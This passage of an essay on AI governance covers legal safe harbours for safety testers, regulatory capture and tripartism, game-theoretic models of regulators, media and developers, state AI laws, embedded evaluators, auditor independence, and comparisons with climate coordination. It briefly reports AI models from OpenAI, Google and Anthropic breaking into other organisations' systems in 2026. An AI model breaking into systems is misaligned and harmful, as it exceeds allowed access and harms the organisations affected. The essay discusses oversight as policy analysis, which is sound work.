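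A researcher with enough computing power may still run into legal trouble. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but safety testers have to make such attempts. The company could close a tester's account or threaten to sue. Some academics have therefore proposed a safe harbour that would protect researchers from both if they act in good faith and report what they find responsibly. A company could offer this protection voluntarily, but it could also withdraw it, and only a legislature could change the law on computer misuse. Researchers would also need a separate right of access to test unreleased models, because a safe harbour wouldn't provide one.

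### A scientific consensus from NeurIPS

Better evidence is of limited use to a government if scientists can't agree on what it means. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants the field's leading conference to help them agree. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and the 2025 conference received over 25,000 submissions. Plenty of people were producing evidence about AI, Bommasani argued, and a team of 96 experts had summarised it in an international report, but nobody had an established process for forming a consensus. (Bommasani wrote this before the UN set up its scientific panel.)

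The proposal borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and starts with cheap trials. The NeurIPS conference could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to resolve conflicting findings, and hold debates, surveying researchers before and after. If the trials failed, the conference could drop the idea.

Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions that hold up policy. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to use evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which evaluations those are. They also disagree about computing-power thresholds like 10²⁶ operations. Some support them, some consider computing power a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with other measures. Agreement on either question could help regulators.

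Some researchers will object that NeurIPS should stick to science, or that its members disagree too much. Bommasani replies that the conference's scope has always grown, and that people with different views of the future can still agree on how to measure things. This is convincing for evaluations and thresholds, but less so for catastrophic risks. AI experts disagree most about extreme possibilities, and Bommasani acknowledges that a search for consensus can play these down. Seeking consensus might therefore help least with the dangers that make people want to govern transformative AI.

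### Who pays the scientists

NeurIPS also has close ties to the companies whose regulation it would be discussing. Bommasani points to the many industry employees who attend, the make-up of the conference's leadership and its extensive dependence on industry funding. He thinks the conference can manage these ties much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. I'm not fully persuaded, because the ties are so common.

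A conference can bar reviewers from judging a colleague's paper, but it would struggle to find enough experts with no ties to industry, which hires most new AI PhDs.

The best evidence on how industry ties affect research comes from medicine. Reviews of drug trials have found that trials paid for by a manufacturer favour its product more often than independent trials do. A sponsor can produce this bias without fraud by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. There is less evidence on AI research, and the effect may not be the same size. But AI developers have similar opportunities to influence findings, since they can choose which questions to fund and which researchers get early access to their systems.

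Public programmes only partly solve this. NAIRR has more than 25 private-sector partners, including major technology companies, according to NSF. Researchers who use a company's donated computers can still criticise its models, but they may worry about whether the donations will continue.

### Authority and consent

Even if a university had computers as powerful as OpenAI's, took no money from industry and could examine every unreleased model, it couldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous one. If its researchers found that a model could help an amateur attack a power grid, they could only warn the developer, the government and the public. In 1974, scientists were able to pause some recombinant DNA experiments by refusing to do them, because they were the ones with the skills to do them. If professors refused to work on frontier AI today, companies could continue without them.

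Scientists inside the companies have more leverage. OpenAI's employees helped reverse the dismissal of their chief executive by threatening to leave, and they could in principle make the same threat over a dangerous model. But that threat would give them no power over their employer's rivals.

A legislature could give a council of scientists the power to license training runs, but the council's authority would then come from the state, just as the rules on recombinant DNA got their force from NIH funding.

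The council would also have to decide whose risks mattered. In the 1970s, critics complained that scientists were taking the lead on matters of public concern. The Asilomar conference left out biological warfare, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Berg defended the omissions, arguing that those problems were still far off and that a short meeting had to concentrate on the immediate dangers. That was a sensible way to run the meeting, but the public might have had other priorities, and it hadn't chosen the people who set the agenda.

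Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much of that risk other people should accept. More money wouldn't give them that authority. Berg thought that where values conflict deeply, compromise might be possible only "by political means, where majority rule prevails".

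## Outside checks on companies and regulators

Researchers who can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model can still expose a regulator who lets it happen. Many advocates of shared governance rely on this kind of check, in which a regulator watches for companies cutting corners and people outside government watch for the regulator getting too friendly with them. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed a version of this idea in *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) and expanded it in the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They describe their case as "purely theoretical", and it concerns business regulation in general.

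### How familiarity leads to capture

Inspectors who deal with the same few companies for years learn how those companies work and can often fix a problem without going to court. The same familiarity helps a company win the inspectors over, or find out which of them take bribes. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors, or hired many inspectors from that industry. Regulators of frontier AI fit this description closely, because they oversee a handful of developers and AISI has recruited its leaders partly from two of them.

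An agency can rotate its inspectors or give them less discretion, but then it also loses the cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite start their analysis of this dilemma with the political scientist John Scholz's game about a polluting company. The table shows how much sulphur the company removes each year and what it pays.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
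| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

A flexible agency overlooks technical breaches, and in return a cooperative company cuts pollution in ways the rules don't require. But whatever the other does, the company saves $1 million by evading, and the agency gets an extra 25 tons of pollution cut by being strict. A strict agency might demand an expensive scrubber from a company that has already found a better way to clean its emissions. If the company evades and the agency is strict, they cut 75 tons for $3 million instead of 100 tons for $2 million. As in the repeated race between companies, cooperation can last if the agency turns strict whenever the company evades.

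Regulatory capture weakens that response. Suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. When a company evades, switching to strictness brings the public that benefit but costs the company $2 million. An agency that cares only about the public will switch, but one that gives the company's costs more than a third of the weight in its decisions won't, so the company can evade every year.

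Ayres and Braithwaite think a little capture is useful, because an agency with some concern for the company's costs won't insist on the unnecessary scrubber. They want regulators to be considerate to companies that cooperate and tough on those that cheat. In the example, though, the same one-third weight produces both kinds of leniency. To separate the two, Ayres and Braithwaite rely on a professional culture that makes it shameful for a regulator to tolerate cheating.

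### A third party at the table

Their other remedy is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group, such as an environmental organisation or a trade union, access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The simplest example is safety in a unionised workplace. An elected worker would accompany the government inspector, attend the meetings afterwards, receive the report, and take the employer to court if the inspector wrongly refused to. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently introduced something like this.

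Giving public-interest groups the right to sue makes capture more expensive. In Scholz's game, a company facing a flexible agency saves $1 million a year by evading. If capturing the agency costs $400,000 a year, the company still gains $600,000. If a public-interest group can also sue, the company has to capture that group too, and at the same price its gain falls to $200,000. With two groups, capture costs $1.2 million and evasion no longer pays. The company can't save money by capturing only some of the groups, because any group it leaves out can sue. Some activists may also be impossible to buy. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a company would be foolish to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

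A campaign group can be useful in negotiations even if it never sues. If the law requires a company to remove 100 tons and the company argues for 80, the regulator might settle for 90. If a group joined the negotiations and demanded 120, the average of the three positions would be 100. Only a demand above 150 would leave the result further from the law than 90 is. This assumes that all three have equal bargaining power, and few campaign groups have as much as a large company.

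### Who guards the guardians?

A company may capture the public-interest group too, and nobody can keep adding new watchdogs to watch the old ones. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "contestable guardianship", which they borrow from the economic theory that a firm with few rivals may still keep its prices low because high prices would attract new ones. Similarly, a group's leaders have a reason to stay honest if their members can see the deals they make and vote them out, or if another group can take their place. Most members needn't pay attention, as long as a few read the reports and complain.

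One of the two authors headed a federation of Australian consumer groups in the early 1980s. The federation could afford to send people to only about 50 product standards committees at a time. The national standards body still warned it when consumers' interests were at stake, because the federation would probably have found out later and caused trouble.

The economic theory has a poor record, however. *Tripartism* concedes in a note that few modern markets are contestable, and that several studies of American airline routes, a popular example of a contestable market, contradicted the theory. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that this doesn't settle whether political influence can be contestable. That's fair, but frontier AI looks like a hard case. Few outsiders can examine a frontier model, and the same ones are used repeatedly. METR investigated Anthropic's break-ins, AISI chose it to review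 the July 2026 test, and it now has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR became too friendly with developers, few organizations could replace it.

Openness is also harder to arrange. Tripartism gives every member of the group access to what the regulator knows, but nobody should send thousands of people a file on how a model could help build a biological weapon. A few representatives could read it under a confidentiality agreement, but the other members would then have trouble judging whether their representatives had done well. Contestable guardianship depends on members being able to judge this.

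### Groups that fight too much

Companies may worry less about captured groups than about groups that sue over everything. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that exclusion causes much of this behaviour. An excluded group can offer its members only symbolic victories and can't tell whether a company is cooperating. In Scholz's game, strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whatever the company does, so a group that doesn't know what the company has done will always demand it. More information could make the group more reasonable.

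The evidence is thin. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it was less effective where labour was more involved. However, Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints, and workers may complain more where enforcement is bad. Tripartism would also give workers much more power than the ability to complain. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite trust interest groups too much in *Responsive Regulation*. It says they underestimate how subtly these groups exert influence, so their reforms are unlikely to serve the general welfare.

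### When regulators look after themselves

In tripartism, the regulator wants to protect the public until somebody captures it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) instead assumes that regulators are self-interested from the start, as a private audit firm might be. In each round of the paper's game, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. The table shows what each receives if the user adopts the system, using one set of values from the paper.

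| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Slacks | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | Less than 4, or a loss | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Slacks | Less than 4, or a loss | 4 | 4 |

Safety costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs it another 0.5. An unsafe developer loses 1.5 if the regulator catches it. If the user doesn't adopt the AI system, nobody earns anything, and anyone who spent money on safety or enforcement loses it.

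Players tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better, so successful strategies spread even if the players aren't rational. Here, a regulator's payoff is 4 for slacking and at most 3.5 for enforcing, so regulators stop enforcing. Unsafe developers then get 4 while safe ones get 3.5, so safe development disappears too. Larger fines don't help, because nobody imposes them. Users keep adopting AI if even unsafe systems are of some use to them, and stop if unsafe systems harm them.

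One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried was a government reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers. A large enough reward brings enforcement back, and developers become safer. But once regulators have nobody left to catch, they stop earning rewards, so they slack off again and unsafe developers return. In some runs this cycle repeated indefinitely. In others, users never came to trust AI, so regulators had nothing to enforce.

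The other remedy was to let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator was doing its job. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then gets nothing, while one that does gets a payoff of 3.5 when developers are safe. Safe development can therefore spread and last without any reward. But this fails if enforcement costs too much. When the cost rises from 0.5 to 5, a regulator loses 1 even when users adopt AI, so it stops enforcing. Cautious users then go without AI, including systems that would have done them some good.

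The failure is relevant because testing frontier models is expensive. A government could pay regulators the same amount regardless of how many people adopted AI, but it would then need another way to find out which regulators were slacking.

### Journalists as watchdogs

Users also need a way to learn which regulators are good. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add media outlets that can investigate either developers or regulators. (Journals published both this paper and the one by Alalawi and colleagues in 2026.) In their model, an outlet that investigates always gets the story right but pays for the work. One that doesn't investigate guesses, and in the simulations it is wrong half the time. Outlets gain reputation from accurate reports and lose it from wrong ones.

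Accurate reporting therefore depends on the cost of investigating. Suppose every user follows the media and an outlet loses 1 unit for a wrong report. If an investigation costs 0.5 units, any reward for accuracy makes it worthwhile. If it costs 5, the reward has to be above 9. When outlets gained little by being right and lost little by being wrong, accurate reporting collapsed in the simulations and unsafe development increased.

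Whom journalists investigate also matters. If they report accurately on developers, users can avoid unsafe systems directly, and developers become safe while regulators do nothing. If they report on regulators instead, users reward the diligent ones, which leads to effective regulation unless enforcement costs too much.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled AI development without a regulator to see whether the media could keep it safe alone. They could if their reports were accurate enough and neither safety nor good journalism was too expensive. Suppose that a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system, that safety costs 2, and that every user follows the same outlet. If the outlet is right 75 per cent of the time, users adopt three-quarters of the safe systems and a quarter of the unsafe ones.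 On average, a safe developer earns 3 and spends 2, leaving 1, and an unsafe developer also earns 1. Safety is therefore more profitable only if the outlet is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

Journalism has sometimes led AI companies to change their behaviour. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that after the news site Vox exposed contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them. The Wall Street Journal's inquiry about Gemini's break-ins had a similar effect on Google.

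But all three papers present models, not observations of real regulators, companies or newspapers. The researchers chose the payoffs, and different payoffs give different results. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture the race between developers and that real companies might move to countries with weaker rules. I think a more serious problem is that unsafe AI harms only its users in these models, so they can protect themselves by refusing it. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face wasn't harmed as a customer. Even careful customers could keep buying a product that works well for them but endangers everyone else.

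### Language models play the game

Balabanova and colleagues, from the same research group, also had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large play the developer, regulator, user and commentator for a single round. Each received a description of the situation and a list of payoffs, and chose "Option A" or "Option B". The commentators usually investigated if accuracy earned them enough reputation, and the regulators were mostly lax. Developers usually acted safely when commentators investigated them, but did so less often when commentators investigated regulators.

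*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used the game without media and found different results with its two models, GPT-4o and Mistral. In single rounds, letting users judge regulators by reputation made the GPT-4o players more trusting and better behaved. With Mistral, it led users to reject AI and developers and regulators to slack off, even when enforcement took few resources. Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while the Mistral ones became less cooperative and then recovered.

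Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with attitudes from their training data. The disagreement makes the simulations poor evidence about people. They are more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to test a policy on simulated citizens, since the choice of model may determine the result.

### State laws on disclosure and audits

Existing laws give outsiders much less power than tripartism would. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers among their employees, and the state attorney general can seek up to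 $1 million for each violation.

The law makes a company's promises binding, but the company still writes them and can weaken them later if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment suggests that this is a realistic possibility.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, except that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. In the two-company race, a penalty changed behaviour only if it exceeded the gain from going fast. These fines are probably too small to do that, so the laws will have to work mostly through publicity.

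Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit can catch a company whose practices differ from what it publishes. But if auditors judge each company against its own framework, a company with a vague framework will find it easy to pass.

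Campaign groups get only part of the role that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for them under tripartism. They can read the published frameworks, which may leave out trade secrets and security details. But neither California nor New York lets them join talks between the state and a developer, or sue a developer if the attorney general does not.

### How Europe drafted its code

The European Union gave outsiders a bigger part in writing the rules. Experts wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI, publishing successive drafts from November 2024 and taking comments from companies, academics and civil society before the final version in July 2025. For developers of the riskiest models, the code's safety and security chapter calls for independent outside evaluators as well as the developer's own staff, with exceptions, for example if a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and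 can't find one.

Participants in the drafting did not have equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had their own workshops with the experts while civil society had far less access. There was a practical reason to consult developers closely, since they know what a model evaluation involves, but close consultation can also favour the companies, even without bribery. Even so, Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

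### Regulators for hire

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes making regulation a competitive business. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would write detailed rules and check compliance, and the government would check their results and cancel the licences of those that failed. Competition should push the regulators to invent cheaper and better tests, which a government agency might be slow to do. Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would choose a regulator under this scheme.

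Companies may pick the most lenient private regulator, as they may with competing voluntary schemes, so the system depends on how well the government supervises the market. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a model to show that paying regulators only when they catch somebody isn't enough. Companies learn how hard the regulators are looking and adjust their behaviour, which leaves the regulators with little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. This avoids the cycle in Alalawi and colleagues' game, where regulators stopped working once there was nobody to catch. But the government needs its own expertise to discover what the regulators missed.

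A 2025 California bill, SB 813, borrowed part of the idea. As introduced, it would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was to be voluntary, but certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This defence would give companies a strong reason to take part, but it would also weaken liability, one of the few pressures that already make them careful. If a certifier was too lenient, injured people could lose their compensation because of the certifier's mistake.

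### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have recently given outside evaluators internal access without a law requiring it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An Update on Independent Evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our First Phase of Embedded Assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

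An assessor working inside a company could examine a model before its release, which is difficult for universities to do. Daily contact may also reveal problems that a formal test would miss, such as staff ignoring a safety procedure when a deadline is close.

Redactions are reasonable in principle, because some details could help readers steal or misuse a model. But readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained dangerous instructions or an embarrassing fact. A regulator with the right to read the full report could check. Delaying publication is a problem if the company releases the model in the meantime, so a safer agreement would let assessors publish at least a short warning before the release.

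Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings. The METR staff can't penalize Anthropic, and no law requires the company to keep them.

### Auditors who depend on the audited

The table compares who does what in these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who pays for checks | Who can punish |
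|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The state sets duties; developers write their own frameworks | Developers and state officials | Each pays for its own work | The state |
| Illinois | As in California and New York | Also independent auditors, from 2028 | Presumably developers | The state |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, under the AI Act | Developers, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | Developers, and the EU for its own office | The European Commission |
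| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write details | Private regulators | Developers | Private regulators, with government behind them |
| Embedded assessors | Developer and assessor agree the scope | Assessors | Depends on the agreement | Nobody; assessors can only publish |

Most of the outside checkers depend on developers for fees, access or both. An auditor who needs a client's repeat business has a reason to be lenient. METR has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure. But it has accepted free access and computing credits, so it still depends on developers, as AISI does.

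*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that shows how serious the problem can be, and that it can be reduced. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid these auditors themselves. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors more for accuracy.

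Under the old system, auditors reported many factories as just within the legal pollution limit when they were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the true figures. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it's hard to say how much each contributed.

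Governments could organise AI audits in the same way. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public authority would choose the assessor and have its own experts repeat some of the tests. A law would guarantee the assessor access, so a developer couldn't get rid of an assessor it disliked.

AI models are harder to audit than chimney emissions. In Gujarat, a second person could measure the same smoke and compare the result with the legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Assigning auditors at random is also less effective when there are only a few to choose from, and some of them may hope to work for a developer one day. The public authority would need people who could tell an honest disagreement from a lenient audit. AISI has such people but cannot require a developer to accept an auditor.

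## Is AI the same kind of coordination problem as climate change?

A government can require audits of every AI developer within its borders, but not of developers abroad, whose models might still harm its citizens. Climate change puts governments in a similar position, because a country that stops emitting carbon dioxide still suffers from everyone else's emissions. People who want countries to cooperate on AI often cite climate change as a precedent or a warning, and in both cases they assume that the incentives are alike.

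### Ten countries that share an atmosphere

Suppose ten countries can each cut one unit of emissions. A country that makes the cut loses 1, and all ten countries, including that one, gain 0.3 each. The cut produces 3 in total benefits, but the country that makes it ends up 0.7 worse off than if it had not cut, whatever the others do. If all ten cut, each gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. If only nine cut, the tenth gains 2.7 and loses nothing. Each country therefore chooses not to cut, and they all end up with 0 instead of 2.

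*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) gives the general condition for the dilemma as b < c < bN, where N is the number of countries, c is the cost of a cut, and b is the benefit of that cut to each country. The example meets this condition, since 0.3 < 1 < 3.

A treaty among four countries could survive. If all four cut emissions, each gains 1.2 and pays 1. If one left, the other three would each gain only 0.9 at a cost of 1, so they would stop cutting too, and the country that left would lose its net gain of 0.2. But the six countries outside the treaty gain 1.2 each without paying, so none of them wants to join. The ten countries together have a net gain of 8, compared with 20 if all of them cut.

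Cheaper technology could end the dilemma. If a cut cost less than 0.3, every country would make one without a treaty. A country large enough to gain more than 1 from its own cut would also act alone.

AI developers have some of the same incentives as greenhouse gas emitters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may invest too little in preventing them.

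### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In the ten-country example, it doesn't matter who makes a cut, because the cuts simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other public goods combine people's efforts differently. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with the walls of a city:

- *Total effort:* the strength of the wall depends on the combined work of all the builders.
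- *Weakest link:* the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as its lowest point.
- *Best shot:* the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies similar categories to states and adds mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do.

Free riding is easiest when one person's work can replace another's. In Varian's total-effort model, the builder with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply best-shot goods even more, but weakest-link goods less. A builder who neglects their stretch of a wall endangers their own house, and nobody else's work can make up for it. But building higher than the lowest stretch adds no protection, so the builder who cares least sets the level for everyone.

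How much damage one defector does depends on how countries' efforts combine. If ten countries contribute equally to a total and one stops, nine-tenths of the effort remains. But if protection depends on the weakest link, one country that does nothing leaves all ten unprotected.

Suppose ten AI developers each have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, and their failures are independent. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each developer would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster.

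Real failures probably aren't independent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites the concern that AI agents built from the same components may share vulnerabilities. If the ten developers' failures always coincided, the chance that all were safe would return to 95 per cent, but any disaster would involve all ten at once. The survey found that only six of the papers linking the two fields dealt with the collective safety of many systems.

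This problem remains even when everyone means well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful mistake becomes more likely as more well-meaning people can act without consulting one another. Suppose ten developers have similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If they decide separately, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one publishes. If at least six of them had to approve publication, the chance would be about three in a million. Developers who read the same research may make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

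### Which type is AI?

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) that AI has problems of all three types. They class breakthroughs in safety research as best-shot problems, because everyone could use a new method once somebody found it. Common standards for assessing safety need broad participation, since developers may otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.

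AI models helping people make biological weapons is a good example of a weakest-link problem. Filters on nine developers' models do little good if the tenth publishes an equally capable model without them, because a would-be attacker will use that one. Losing control of a very powerful model might also be a weakest-link problem, if no other country or company could contain it. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a less extreme case, because they harmed particular organisations but left everyone else's defences intact.

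More gradual harms, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs, are closer to total-effort problems, because each careful developer reduces them somewhat. Cybersecurity is a mixture, because one laboratory can find and fix a flaw in a program that millions of people use, but each organisation still has to install the fix.

The type of coordination problem also affects which laws work. Suppose a developer and a hospital that uses its model must both be careful to prevent an accident. If the developer had to compensate the hospital for every accident, the hospital would have less reason to take care. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better for weakest-link problems like this one. Under that rule, a court sets a standard of care, and only a party that falls below it pays. Both parties then have a reason to meet the standard, but the court has to know what counts as adequate care,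 which is hard to judge for a new kind of model.

### Experiments with a danger point

Climate change may have danger points, such as a temperature at which an ice sheet collapses, and cooperation could be easier if countries know where one is. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* considers a case in which the world can't stay below the danger point unless large emitters such as China and the United States cut emissions. Each would then want to cut if it was confident that enough others would. This is a coordination problem, which talking can help to solve.

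*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would meet a known target. Each student in a group of six received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If not, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

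An equal share of the target was €20, which left each student €20 to keep. If nobody contributed, each could expect to keep €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 per cent, one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, missing the target paid better than reaching it, so failure made sense. At 90 per cent it was a costly mistake, and the groups that failed missed the target only narrowly.

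Barrett and Dannenberg then made the danger point itself uncertain. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

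When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, every group failed. On average, these groups pledged about 158 chips but bought only 77. All ten groups also failed when both the size of the loss and the number of chips needed were uncertain.

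The payoffs explain why. If the group needs 150 chips and the others buy 15 each, the tenth student can save €5 by skipping the expensive chips but will lose €15 in the disaster. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Including the usual €0.05 return, that chip is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group, but an expensive chip costs €1. Each student therefore gains by not buying it, even though the group loses, so the uncertainty has turned a coordination problem back into the ten-country dilemma.

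This result may not be robust. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2019), in *Threshold public good games under uncertainty with different summation technologies*, registered a plan to repeat the experiment. When they ran it in Vienna, six of ten groups reached the required total when they knew it, and uncertainty about the total lowered the average chance of success only to 50 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The Vienna students mostly kept their pledges. The Magdeburg students had first played five practice rounds, which may have taught them that pledges meant little.

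The Vienna experiment also had a weakest-link version, in which every member had to reach the required level. Nine of ten groups managed this when they knew the level. When they didn't, the average chance of success was 15 per cent. Most people still contributed generously, but a few low contributors were enough to make the whole group fail. This is worrying for AI if its worst risks depend on the least careful developer.

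Better science might help by narrowing the uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups knew the danger point was $120, and nine out of ten reached it. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and three out of ten contributed at least $120. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Four out of ten contributed at least $120 after learning that the danger point lay between $84 and $156, and seven out of ten did so after learning that it lay between $108 and $132. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance, but the more precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game.

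These experiments involved small sums, and the players were equally rich and faced the same loss. Countries and AI companies are much less equal. Free riders in the games also gained only the money they saved, while a reckless AI developer might hope to gain much more.

The uncertainty about AI is also of a worse kind, because nobody has a recognised scale for measuring how dangerous it is. Climate scientists can at least state a range in recognised units. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the danger point for the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. American bills and laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which developers have duties, but it doesn't mark a point at which models become dangerous. Anthropic had this problem when it tested its models for biological weapons risk. The models passed the quick tests,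 but nobody could say how dangerous that made them.

### Climate and AI, point by point

| | Climate change | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | A few large emitters, though every country contributes | A handful of developers, mostly American or Chinese |
| Speed | Damage builds up over decades | Capabilities can change within months |
| Measurement | Tonnes of emissions | No agreed unit of safety |
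| Gain from defecting | Avoids the cost of cutting emissions | May win a lasting lead |
| Reversibility | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but each tonne adds little | Nobody can recall published weights, and one failure could be enormous |
| What restraint means | Paying for cleaner energy | Delaying or giving up a prize |

AI is easier to manage than climate change because fewer actors are decisive. China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of the world's greenhouse gases, but a treaty among them would still leave out a large share of emissions. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI developers. That advantage could shrink as other countries copy the leaders' work.

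AI is harder to coordinate on than climate change because it develops faster and compliance is harder to measure. A government that misses its emissions target can try again next year, and outsiders can use its fuel consumption to estimate how far it fell short. A developer that secretly skips a safety test may have released its next model before anyone finds out.

AI may differ from climate change most in how much the winner of a race could gain. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that most coordination problems get easier over time. Overfishing eventually leaves too few fish to be worth cheating for, and fishing crews that meet every season can punish cheats. By contrast, AI capability doesn't run out with use, the first developer to build AGI might keep its lead permanently, and rivals can't easily see one another's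 safety failures. Nuclear weapons also offered a great advantage, but a country that survived a first strike could retaliate, while one that lost a race to superintelligence might have no way to do so.

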